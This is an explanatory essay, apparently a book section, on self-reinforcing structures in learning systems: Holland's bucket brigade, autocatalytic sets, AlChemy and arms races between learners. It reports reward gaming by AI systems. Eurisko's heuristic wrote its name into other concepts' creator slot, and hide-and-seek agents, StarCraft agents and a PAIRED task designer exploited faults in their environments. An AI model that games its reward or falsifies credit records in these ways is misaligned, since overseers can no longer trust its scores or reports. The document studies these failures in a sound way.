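The reward reaches C in the first run, B in the second and A in the third. No rule needs to store the whole sequence. Each rule's strength settles where its bid equals its income. At a strength of 1,000, a rule bids 100 and receives 100.

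Holland then considers a rule, D, that would "parasitize" C. C needs a message from another rule and a suitable situation in the environment. B provides both, but D only posts the message. C then often fails to act, so D loses its bid and receives nothing in return. Holland concludes that D eventually becomes too weak to compete.

His payment rules imply a slightly different result. D's bid shrinks with its strength, so its strength falls only until its average income covers its bid. If C happens to act after D a fifth of the time and pays 100, D receives 20 on average and its strength settles at 200. D would lose to B, but it could still win whenever no stronger rule is bidding.

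D does better if it acts at the same time as B, a case that Holland mentions but leaves aside. B creates the right situation, C acts, and C splits its payment of 100 equally between B and D. Both settle at a strength of 500, although D has done nothing useful. With nine rules like D, B would settle at only 100 and could be outbid by a mediocre rival with a strength of 150. If B stopped acting, C would lose the situation it needs, and the useless rules would lose their income too.

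The bucket brigade has a weakness: it rewards rules for being active at the right moment, whether or not they made a difference. This is sometimes useful. Holland describes a general "going home" rule that stays active throughout a trip and receives a share of the reward on arrival. The next time the rule that started the trip acts, the "going home" rule passes it some of that reward. But a useless rule that stayed active for the whole trip would get the same share. The Hayek machine, a later market of competing rules, sets stricter conditions for payment.

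### A heuristic that claimed other discoveries

Holland's useless rule collects payments through the normal procedure, but a heuristic in the program Eurisko gained credit by changing the record of which heuristic had discovered what. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford, used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, to combine and modify concepts. In 1981 it won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet it had designed with Lenat's help.

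Eurisko stored each concept as a list of labeled entries, or slots. The Worth slot held a value from 0 to 1,000, and the My Creator slot named the person or heuristic that had produced the concept. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that heuristics were concepts too, so one heuristic could examine and modify another. This let the program improve its own methods, but it also let heuristics change the records used to judge them.

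Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat once noticed a new heuristic whose Worth kept rising even though it had no useful function. The heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator.

The heuristic's value rose because Eurisko treated the creator's name as evidence of a contribution. According to Lenat, Eurisko preferred heuristics with higher Worth when other considerations were equal, so false credit could have made the heuristic run more often and claim more concepts. Johnson does not report whether this happened, and the limit of 1,000 would have stopped the rise in Worth in any case. Johnson says that the heuristic had in effect learned to cheat, but a modification that happened to write its name into the right slot would have been enough, without any idea of cheating.

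Lenat usually left Eurisko running overnight and checked the results in the morning. He could remove a useless heuristic once he noticed it, but a high Worth score would have made it look like one of the best. Write protection on the My Creator slot would have prevented this trick, but not another kind of faulty heuristic that Johnson mentions, which did little except trigger itself repeatedly and trapped the program in an endless loop.

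### Demons in imperfect search

In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth (2020) proposes a general pattern behind such cases. A search process looks for improvements but checks only some of the possibilities. Gradient descent, for instance, follows the slope at its current position and can miss a deep valley behind a small hill. A structure that happens to influence where the search goes next may push it towards places where the structure becomes stronger. Wentworth calls the result of this feedback a *demon*, though the word implies no intention.

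One of his examples is a gene on the Y chromosome that causes more sons to be born. The gene spreads because every son of a carrier inherits it, even as the shortage of females threatens the species. Natural selection normally favors genes that help their carriers reproduce, but this gene gains by changing which offspring selection acts on.

Wentworth illustrates the idea with a ball that rolls down a hilly surface. Bumps beside its path steer it, and the ball ends up following those that steer it most effectively. Over time they become walls that hold it in a long, shallow channel. This story doesn't explain why a bump would grow as the ball moves, so a reader built a small mathematical model in which bumps do grow. It uses gradient descent to minimize

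L = −x₀ + ε(x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₆s₁₆)

The first term rewards the search whenever it increases x₀, which it could do forever. Each s is a repeating pattern of hills made from random waves, and each pattern has its own coordinate that controls the height of its hills. The constant ε is 0.0025, so the seventh pattern has a weight of only 0.01 when x₇ is 4. When x₇ is 400, the weight is 1, and the pattern's slopes can be as steep as the pull towards larger x₀. If the seventh pattern has ridges that deflect the search towards larger x₇, those ridges increase the pattern's own weight.

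For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Between steps 2,500 and 4,000, a combination of patterns strengthened rapidly. After that, the search was stuck in a valley and x₀ almost stopped rising.

The model shows that a search can strengthen an obstacle until the obstacle traps the search. It is weaker evidence for competition between obstacles, which is central to Wentworth's idea. Another reader got a similar result with only one pattern, which had no competitors. The search may have run into the first ridge that deflected it. The builder also added the feedback by hand, by letting each coordinate control the height of its own hills, and acknowledged that the model provides little evidence about how common demons are elsewhere.

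The same doubt applies to Eurisko. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested the self-crediting heuristic as an example of a demon, then questioned it, because the program might have stayed stuck with that heuristic instead of producing heuristics that were better and better at crediting themselves. Wentworth replied that a demon requires a process that selects among competing structures. By this standard, a single heuristic with an undeserved score is only a bad point where the search gets stuck.

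### How far the likeness goes

Parasites on code and on credit both depend on something else that does productive work. Tierra's parasite needs a program with copying code, Holland's useless rule needs B to create the right situation, and Eurisko's heuristic needs valuable concepts that it can be credited with. A parasite gains nothing once its hosts are gone, so it can limit its own growth by displacing them.

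These parasites harm their hosts in different ways. A Tierra parasite leaves its host's code intact and only competes with it for space and time. An Avida parasite directly reduces its host's processor time, as each useless rule added to a bucket brigade directly reduces the credit that the useful rule receives. A defense that stops parasites from taking their hosts' processor time would therefore not work against Tierra's parasites, which use their own.

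The larger difference is that Tierra's parasites reproduce. Their copies vary, which is how one of them got past the hosts' resistance. A rule with undeserved credit grows stronger but remains a single rule, so it cannot adapt if the designer changes the payments. The two cases become substantively alike when a system uses credit to decide which rules to copy. Holland expected a genetic algorithm, which breeds new rules from successful ones, to work alongside the bucket brigade. A useless rule with high strength could then have offspring, and any variants that collected more undeserved payments would spread.

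For the toy model, "parasite" is only a metaphor, because a ridge has only self-reinforcing growth in common with a parasite. The ridge diverts the search, but no other component supplies it with anything, and the pull towards larger x₀ is as strong at the end as at the beginning. The ridge also makes no copies of itself and has no host that could become rare.

### Large trained networks

No published experiment appears to have shown a structure of this kind in a large neural network. Ordinary training is also less prone to false credit than Eurisko or the bucket brigade was. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error and adjusts the weight accordingly. A component that does not affect the error gets no adjustment, even if it is often active alongside useful components, and it cannot add its name to a record of successes.

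Steering remains possible in principle, because gradient descent still uses only the local slope. A component could affect the error so that later updates strengthen it and keep the network away from better solutions. However, the toy model has 17 coordinates and a large network has billions, which give the search many more ways around an obstacle. A trial with 1,000 coordinates seemed to be heading for a similar trap, but the feedback was still built in, so the trial does not show that such feedback arises in real training.

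One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that a search on a computer can also return to a saved state or restart from a random one, so an obstacle can delay the search but need not stop it permanently. Saved states would also let researchers test whether a component grew by steering the search. They could remove the component from an early saved copy of a network, continue training, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run that kept it. If the component did grow by steering the search, it should grow in the run that kept it, and that run should end with a higher error. The error comparison is necessary because useful components also grow during training.

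## Sets of programs that produce one another

A group of programs that produce one another can multiply even though none of them copies itself. Each type helps another, whereas a parasite takes help from its host and gives none in return. Suppose each program of type A writes one new B an hour, and each B writes four new As. More As lead to more Bs, which lead to more As, so while there is room for all of them, the group soon grows at the same rate as a population in which every program copies itself twice an hour. Two is the geometric mean of the two writing rates, one and four, so this self-reinforcing growth ends if either type stops writing the other, however fast the remaining type writes. Doubling the whole group doubles its output, so the growth exponent is 1, as it is for an ordinary copier.

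### Autocatalytic sets

A *catalyst* speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In 1971 Stuart Kauffman introduced the *autocatalytic set*, a group of molecules that catalyze one another's formation from simple ingredients in the environment. No molecule in the group has to carry instructions for copying itself.

Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later made the idea exact. As Hordijk (2023) explains in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, the definition starts with a list of reactions, a list of which molecules catalyze which reactions, and a *food set* of molecules that the environment supplies. A group of reactions is an autocatalytic set if it meets two conditions:

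- Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or something the group's own reactions can build from food.
- Every ingredient of every reaction is also either food or something the group can build from food.

An algorithm can find the largest such set. It starts with all the reactions and works out which molecules they can build from the food, ignoring whether the reactions have catalysts. It then removes each reaction that lacks an ingredient or an available catalyst. The remaining reactions may build fewer molecules, so the algorithm repeats both steps until it finds no more reactions to remove. If no reactions remain, the system contains no autocatalytic set.

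Suppose the food consists of a and b, and there are five reactions.

| Reaction | Catalyst | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b → ab | ba | Stays | Stays |
| b + a → ba | ab | Stays | Stays |
| ab + x → abx | ab | Struck out, because nothing supplies x | |
| a + a → aa | None | Struck out, because it has no catalyst | |
| b + b → bb | aa | Stays | Struck out, because nothing makes aa any more |

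A third pass changes nothing, so the first two reactions form the set. Each needs the other's product as its catalyst, so one of them has to happen without a catalyst before the set can start. Hordijk points out that chemical reactions can do this, but more slowly, so the set may take time to form. Programs often have no slower alternative, because an instruction has no effect unless a processor runs it. Two programs that write each other may therefore need a programmer, a random fault or a third program to produce the first one.

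The definition also allows reactions that the others don't depend on. For example, if ab helped to turn ab and a into aba, that reaction would pass both tests, but removing it would leave the other two reactions intact. Removing either of those two would end the whole set. Hordijk calls a set *irreducible* if it contains no smaller autocatalytic set. A set depends on every one of its reactions only if it is irreducible. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, which extends the idea of autocatalytic sets to human behavior, omits this condition.

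A set that passes the test may still not grow, because the definition doesn't include reaction rates. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (Hordijk and Steel, 2012) therefore simulates the flow of molecules through such sets, and concludes that they are viable and outcompete non-autocatalytic sets.

### How much help a set needs

Researchers usually study how often these sets arise in a model whose molecules are all the strings that can be made from two letters, up to some maximum length. Reactions join two strings or split one, and every string has the same small chance of catalyzing any given reaction. For strings of up to 10 letters, *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) reports that no autocatalytic sets appeared when a string catalyzed fewer than 1.20 reactions on average, and that the first sets appeared just above that level. *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic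 Sets* puts the requirement at one to two reactions per molecule even for strings of up to 20 letters, almost a hundred times less than theory had predicted.

The requirement is easy to meet in a varied mixture because longer strings add reactions faster than they add molecules. There are 65,534 strings of up to 15 letters and about 850,000 ways to join two strings into one of these. If each string has a one-in-a-million chance of catalyzing any given reaction, the average string catalyzes about 0.85 reactions. Allowing strings of 16 letters raises the average to about 1.8. This agrees with *Required Levels of Catalysis*, which finds that, at the same chance of catalysis, sets appear once strings reach 15 or 16 letters.

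In *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, Kauffman describes the change as sudden. As diversity increases, isolated reactions gain catalysts first, then pairs and clusters of neighboring reactions do. A few more catalyzed reactions then link most of the clusters into one giant network, which contains an autocatalytic set.

Real catalysts do not help reactions at random. In *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity*, Hordijk, Wills and Steel (2013) used a more realistic pattern, in which a molecule's structure affects what it can catalyze, and found that the simple model still predicted some properties accurately and others slightly less so. Sets may form even more easily if a few molecules catalyze very many reactions. According to *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016), the average level of catalysis required in that case did not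 seem to rise with the maximum molecule length, whereas it does rise when catalysis is evenly spread. None of these figures applies directly to programs, because the chance that one program's output helps another depends on the programming language and on what the programs do.

### The hypercycle and its parasites

The members of an autocatalytic set need not be replicators. In Eigen and Schuster's hypercycle, every member is one, but it can replicate only with help from the member before it in the ring. *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial mutualists and their parasites* gives equations for a ring of two. While space is plentiful, they reduce to

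dN₁/dt = αN₁N₂ − δN₁

and the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each member, α is the strength of the help, and δ is the death rate. If the two numbers are equal, growth before deaths is proportional to the square of the population, which is the p = 2 case of the growth law. A small ring therefore dies out. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, each member needs more than 10 of the other to grow, so a ring with 11 of each expands and a ring with 9 of each disappears.

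Suppose that a mutant, P, receives help from member 1, as member 2 does, but does not help member 1 in return. In a well-mixed soup, member 2 grows at αN₁ − δ per unit and P grows at βN₁ − δ, where β is the strength of the help P receives. The ratio of P to member 2 therefore changes at the proportional rate (β − α)N₁. If β is even slightly larger than α, P eventually displaces member 2. Member 1 then loses its helper and dies out, which leaves P without a helper too. If β is smaller than α, P disappears instead.

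Selection in a mixed soup does not protect member 2's ability to help member 1, because P benefits just as much from the extra copies of member 1. The biologist John Maynard Smith made this objection soon after Eigen and Schuster published their main work, according to the review article *Hypercycle*. The review adds that rings of five or more members go through unstable cycles in which chance can eliminate one member and break the ring. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* describes another kind of parasite, which short-circuits the ring by helping a member further along instead of the next one.

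Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg showed in 1991 that a hypercycle can resist parasites if its members interact only with their neighbors. In their simulation on a grid, the members formed rotating spiral waves that spread outwards from a center. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* explains that once the spirals have formed, they push any new parasite to the outer edge, where it decays. A parasite placed exactly in the center can kill its spiral, but neighboring spirals then take over the space, and the parasite either dies or lingers in an enclosed pocket. *Spatial heterogeneity promotes coexistence of rock-paper-scissor metacommunities* (2012) says that selection between whole spirals can outweigh the parasite's advantage within a spiral. The spirals also stabilized hypercycles of more than four members.

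A parasite present from the beginning is harder to push out, because no spirals have formed yet. In the simulations in *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information*, spirals expanding from centers that escaped early infection could still drive the parasites away.

However, this protection depends on regular spirals. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* reports that spirals do not form if the members differ too much, and that a hypercycle becomes unstable when mutation can change its members' properties. Some other groups of replicators, whose waves are less regular, resisted parasites despite continual mutation. Enclosing the members in separate compartments can also protect against parasites, because neighboring compartments can outcompete one that a parasite has ruined.

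### Functions that act on functions

In the early 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built AlChemy (short for Algorithmic Chemistry), a soup of programs in which mutually producing sets form. It uses the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs, inputs and outputs are all functions. The identity function, λx.x, returns whatever it receives. The function λx.λy.x takes a function g and returns a new function that ignores its own input and always outputs g. Applying one function to another can therefore produce a third that was not in the soup before.

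AlChemy starts with a "soup" of random functions, typically 1,000. In each "collision," it picks two at random, applies the first to the second and simplifies the result. It adds the result to the soup and deletes a random function to make room. The two that collided stay in the soup, so they act like catalysts. Some functions would go on simplifying forever, so AlChemy abandons a collision that takes too many steps.

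Fontana and Buss found that functions that made copies, such as the identity function, quickly took over. When they banned collisions that merely copied one of the colliding functions, sets emerged whose members produced one another. They also found larger organizations, made of two such sets and additional functions that linked them.

Thirty years later, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reran the original program with minor repairs for *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*. In one run with copying banned, four functions replaced all the others within about 35,000 collisions. Of the 16 ordered pairs these functions can form, 12 produced a member of the group, and the ban blocked the other four pairs because they would have made copies.

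The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations without the ban on copying. After the first million collisions in each simulation, they added 100 random functions and ran another million collisions, and they did this five times. Many runs ended with only a few kinds of function, as Fontana and Buss had reported, but others kept tens or hundreds. One held steady at about 380 kinds despite the additions. Complex organizations can therefore form without a ban on copying.

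To test whether the identity function could still destroy them, Mathis and colleagues took 50 final populations and replaced part of each with identity functions. Even when they replaced 90%, most populations did not collapse into identity functions alone within a million collisions. When they left only a single other function, collapse still took a relatively long time. The identity function copies any function it is applied to, which helps explain these results. In a soup full of identity functions, each rival is copied at the same rate per unit as the identity function itself. A population counted as surviving if any other function remained, and after large replacements the surviving organization often looked little like the original.

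Smaller disturbances had mixed effects. When the researchers exchanged 10 of the 1,000 functions in populations that had formed under the ban, some populations returned to nearly the same set of functions and others ended up with a different set. In some populations, the functions had kept changing even without a disturbance.

Organizations from different runs rarely combined. Mathis and colleagues put 455 pairs together and compared each result with the two originals, measuring similarity as the number of kinds two populations shared divided by the number of distinct kinds across both. About 68% of the results barely resembled either original. One organization dominated in 27%, and both remained recognizable in only 5%. The researchers call the most common outcome "mutual destruction," but part of it may be ordinary turnover, since some populations lose their original members even when left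 alone.

The outcome depended heavily on the starting functions. With a second method of generating random functions, the soup collapsed into identity functions even though copying was banned. Other functions kept producing the identity, and once it was common, the ban blocked most collisions involving it. AlChemy therefore shows that mutually producing sets can arise from random programs, but not that they arise from every random mixture.

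In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) tried to steer the soup towards useful functions. They added "amplifiers," functions that test another function and return copies of it if it passes, or the amplifier itself if it fails. When a soup began with at least 10% amplifiers and more than 0.16% functions that add one to a number, these add-one functions exceeded 20% of the soup in half the runs, but they never reached that level without amplifiers. But amplifiers could not create the functions they tested for. From one standard set of three starting functions, a function that adds two numbers appeared in only one of 1,000 soups and disappeared before an amplifier could copy it.

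Some functions passed a test without doing the intended job. For instance, a function that always returns 5 would pass a test of computing 2 + 3. These "tricksters" resemble Holland's useless rules, which received credit for what other rules did. The targets depend on the amplifiers, but the researchers had to add new amplifiers every 100,000 collisions to replace those randomly deleted, so amplifiers and targets do not form a mutually sustaining set.

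### Programs that need ingredients

AlChemy creates new functions from nothing and deletes old ones at random. In *Combinatory Chemistry*, Kruszewski and Mikolov (2020) instead kept the amount of material constant. Their programs are strings of three letters, S, K and I, with brackets to group them, and they follow the rules of combinatory logic:

- I f becomes f.
- K f g becomes f.
- S f g x becomes f x (g x).

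The rule for S uses x twice, so the program needs a second copy of x from the soup to take this step. Each step releases the letter it has used, and K also releases the discarded g. Programs join or split at random when they cannot take a step. The number of letters never changes, so the programs compete for them.

The program SII(SII) consists of two copies of the block SII. In its first step, it absorbs a third SII from the soup, releases an S and becomes I(SII)(I(SII)). Two more steps release the two Is and restore the original program, which has now broken one block down into letters. The table shows this program and two others, each of which starts as two copies of a block A.

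| Block A | Blocks absorbed per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 | The program maintains itself |
| S(SI)I | 2 | The program grows by one block |
| SI(S(SK)I) | 3 | The program makes a copy of itself |

In each case, one absorbed block ends up as loose letters.

Long blocks rarely form by chance, so Kruszewski and Mikolov added a device that assembled missing blocks from loose letters, up to a set length. They ran ten simulations at each length limit, with 10,000 letters and 10 million steps. The self-maintaining program formed without the device. Growing programs appeared once the device could assemble blocks of four letters, and the self-copying program appeared at higher limits. Kruszewski and Mikolov do not report how often each type formed.

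Once letters became scarce, the growing programs did best. If SII(SII) breaks in half, neither half works, but a long growing program can lose a block and continue. At one setting, a growing program quickly drove the self-copying program to extinction. The device may have contributed by letting all the programs draw on the same loose letters.

Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021) therefore removed it in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* and ran a soup of one million letters for 1,000 units of time. All three types still emerged, but the self-copying program died out at about time 200 and returned at about time 400 for only two cycles of reproduction. It needed three six-letter blocks per cycle. By their formula for random joining and splitting, each extra letter makes a particular string about 12.7 times rarer, so a given six-letter block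 would be about 2,000 times rarer than a given three-letter one.

These programs are weaker evidence of mutual help than the sets in AlChemy. Kruszewski and Mikolov treat the catalyst condition as automatically met, because every rule runs quickly without a separate catalyst. The self-maintaining cycle also consists of successive stages of one program, so it is more like an individual that needs food than a group whose members produce one another.

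### Whether learning agents form such sets

Theorists have extended autocatalytic sets beyond chemistry, for example to thought and culture in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017). The definition could be applied to learning agents by treating each agent's task as a reaction. The food would be whatever the operators supply, such as processor time, trained models and instructions. Another agent's output could be an ingredient or a catalyst. The pruning algorithm could then search a log of which agents used which outputs for autocatalytic sets. But the log would not show whether an agent needed the outputs it used.

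To show that a set of programs is mutually dependent, an experimenter would have to show that each member's activity depends on another member's output, and that removing one member makes the rest collapse. The experimenter should remove each member in turn, because a single removal is not enough. Suppose a planner gives tasks to a coder, which passes code to a tester. Removing the planner stops everything, but the planner may keep working without the tester. The three are mutually dependent only if the planner needs the tester's reports to make further plans. If two testers can do the same job, the experimenter should remove both at once, since the group might survive the loss of either one.

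Mutual dependence also need not produce growth. If a scheduler runs every agent once a minute, more output from one cannot make the others run more often. To find a self-reinforcing loop, the experimenter would have to increase one agent's output and check whether the others produce more as a result, including more of what the first agent needs.

Two cases from earlier sections come close to such a set. In the GPU queue of Huang and colleagues, agents A and C supported each other, but only for one job each, and they did not create more agents or processor time. The rules in Holland's bucket brigade depend on one another for longer. Without rule C's payments, rule B would keep paying rule A until B became too weak to compete, and A would then lose its income too. Without A's message, neither B nor C would act. Holland's payment rules therefore imply both kinds of dependence, with the external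 reward as food. But he designed these rules to pay one another within one program, so they do not show that separate learners would develop such a set themselves. Agents that maintain a shared message board would be a more natural group to test.

Learning makes the removal test harder to interpret, because the remaining agents may learn to do the missing agent's job. The experimenter would have to measure their activity immediately after the removal and again after further training. If they recover only once another agent has taken over the job, the group needed the job done, but not by that particular agent.

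## Arms races between learners, and whether they keep going

Rival learners create problems for one another, unlike the members of an autocatalytic set, which supply what the others need. When one learner finds a better attack, its opponent has to find a better defense, which makes the attack obsolete. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a sequence of problems an *autocurriculum*. A curriculum in machine learning is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to guide training, but here the learners create the series themselves by adapting to each other.

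Go illustrates the difference an opponent makes. If a single player places stones to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing stones in between, people have been studying the game for thousands of years.

An opponent also makes a learner explore, even if the learner takes no random actions like those of the Q-learners in the orchard. When the opponent adapts, the learner's old behavior earns less, and the learner moves to new behavior by following the reward. The parasites in Avida had this effect on their hosts.

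An arms race between learners is a loop, but not necessarily a self-reinforcing one. A rival's improvement gives a learner a reason to change, but it doesn't give the learner more memory, processor time or learning ability. New strategies could therefore appear faster and faster, slow down or stop.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on this question. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and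 only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents received no reward for using objects.

The agents learned through *self-play*, competing against copies of themselves. They shared one network, but each acted on its own observations and memory. Their strategies went through six phases.

| Phase | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
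| 2 | Hiders build shelters from locked boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the race to end with the fourth phase, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool.

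Getting that far required large-scale training. With the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to learn to defend against ramps. Each update of the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch hardly changed the number of games needed, but according to OpenAI, agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 did not reach the fourth phase within the allotted games. The agents also went through fewer phases when the starting layouts varied less.

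Rewards alone cannot show whether the agents were improving, because one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams improve equally, their rewards stay the same. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The researchers therefore tested the trained agents on five other tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of them. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, the agents learned slightly more slowly than networks that started untrained, and ended at the same level. Hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, so this suggests that much of their skill was specific to the game.

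### Faults in the simulated world

Box surfing depended on a quirk of the simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself. This worked even when it stood on a box it was holding, so the box moved with it. The fifth and sixth phases therefore resulted from how the designers programmed movement, not from hide-and-seek as people play it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe other exploits from the same project. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders grabbed a wall and kept running away behind it indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalized agents that left it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub reports that seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

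The collection contains 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, and 16 of them had not been documented before. In several, a learner used a fault in its environment as a resource:

- Agents in the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over and won battles for them.
- A program trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom learned to move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting.
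- An evolutionary search for a circuit that produces a steady wave found one that instead picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behavior is commonplace in modern AI. Their examples show that it occurs in a wide range of settings: physics engines, commercial games, neural networks and physical hardware. But they selected the examples for being surprising and did not count the training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so the collection cannot show how often learners exploit faults.

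In an arms race, a fault in the environment can extend the contest or end it. The hiders could counter surfing by locking the boxes, which led to a further phase. The seekers could not counter hiders who ran away forever, so that exploit would have ended the race if the researchers hadn't changed the environment. The sequence of six phases therefore resulted partly from the researchers' repairs as well as from the competition.

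### A language model writes Core War programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied an arms race in the programming game Core War. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals.

A run starts with one program. In the first round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and revises programs over many steps to find one that defeats the starting program. The best becomes the round's champion. In the next round, the model searches for a program that does well in a battle against both earlier programs at once, and the list of opponents grows by one each round.

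A program scores more the longer it survives and the more rivals it outlives. In a battle of two, 2 points are spread evenly over the battle, and the programs still running at each moment split them equally. If one stops halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The researchers averaged each result over 20 battles with random starting positions.

Within a round, the search sorts programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each kind. A weak program with unusual behavior can then survive long enough to become the starting point for a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search found worse programs, especially in later rounds.

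The researchers ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. Without any search, a program from the language model defeated 1.7% of the human programs on average. After the search, 89.1% of the human programs lost to at least one of the new programs. But each new program was a specialist, and on average it defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs.

With more rounds, the programs became more general. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of the human programs. One program defeated 80% and tied with another 4%.

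The champions of different runs also became more alike in behavior, as measured by their scores against each of the 317 opponents, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, by different genetic routes. The effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Part of it may come from the gain in generality, because two programs that defeat nearly every opponent have nearly the same scores, even if they fight very differently.

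Digital Red Queen is a one-sided arms race, since the old champions never change. The design also slows the race, because each new champion changes the problem less than the one before. The latest champion is one of two opponents in the second round, but one of ten in the tenth.

### Improvement, cycling and standstill

A learner can defeat every new opponent without getting better overall. Suppose each version of a learner trains only against the version before it in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats the previous one, but the fourth is no better than the first. The experimenter has to match new versions against much older ones to detect such a cycle.

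| Outcome | Newest version against the previous one | Newest version against much older ones | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | Wins | Wins | Self-play in Go |
| Cycling | Wins | Beats some and loses to others | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Standstill | Does no better than an equal | Wins only if they date from before the standstill | A simple game that both sides have solved |

Go is the clearest case of lasting improvement. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that people had developed, then dropped some of them for new variations. Dharna and colleagues say that professional players now study these variations. Leibo and colleagues note that forgetting did no harm here, presumably because the discarded moves were worse.

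Forgetting is harmful when a learner loses the ability to beat an old strategy, because that strategy can then return. Successful self-play programs therefore usually train against many past versions of themselves as well as the latest. In Digital Red Queen, increasing the number of opponents from one to ten reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77%.

Remembering past opponents doesn't help a learner improve at a game that has no room for improvement. Against equal numbers of rocks, papers and scissors, every choice wins as often as it loses, so the learner stops gaining when it stops cycling. A learner can also improve while cycling. Core War programs went through many cycles but still became more general, even when they trained only against the latest champion. They may have avoided the worst effects of forgetting because each round's search started with all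 the earlier champions in its collection.

Arms races are expected to stall in games with few strategies. Leibo and colleagues expect learners in such games to approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hide-and-seek has far more possible moves, but Baker and colleagues also think its strategies are limited and that a seventh phase is unlikely without changes to the environment.

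A race can also stall because one side sets problems that the other cannot solve. Dharna and colleagues describe a method called PAIRED, in which one program designs tasks for two learners and is rewarded more for a larger gap between their scores. This was meant to produce tasks that one learner could already do and the other could still learn. In a robotics version, the designing program appeared to distinguish between the learners. It applied strong forces to one and made the task easy for the other, and training failed.

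### When harder exploitation lowers the reward

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers usually train AI systems as if the world would not respond to them. They describe a condition under which this makes further training harmful. Let θ be the adjustable settings of a policy, J_train the reward it would earn according to past data, and J_deploy the reward it earns once others have adapted to it. The policy is *self-undermining* if

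∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. If the product is negative, a small step in the direction that most improves the training result makes the real result worse.

For example, suppose that in past data, every thousand links to a website brought it 100 visitors a day, so a program buys links for the site. A search engine detects this and, for every thousand links bought, reduces the value of all the links by another 10% of their original value.

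| Links bought | Visitors predicted from past data | Visitors after the search engine responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 160 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Beyond 5,000 links, each purchase raises the predicted number of visitors but reduces the actual number. At 8,000, buying more links still adds visitors at a rate of 20 per thousand links, but the search engine's further response removes them at a rate of 80 per thousand. Trivedi and colleagues split the change in the same way, into a direct effect and an effect through others' adaptation.

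The paper's proof assumes that the others choose their best responses, that these responses change smoothly with θ and harm the policy, and that the policy would keep improving if nobody responded. It concludes that the policy is self-undermining if the responses are strong enough. This is correct but close to what the proof assumes, and it does not establish how often real responses are that strong. The paper gives many examples of people, institutions and programs that adapt to a new system, but these do not show whether further training would lower the system's reward.

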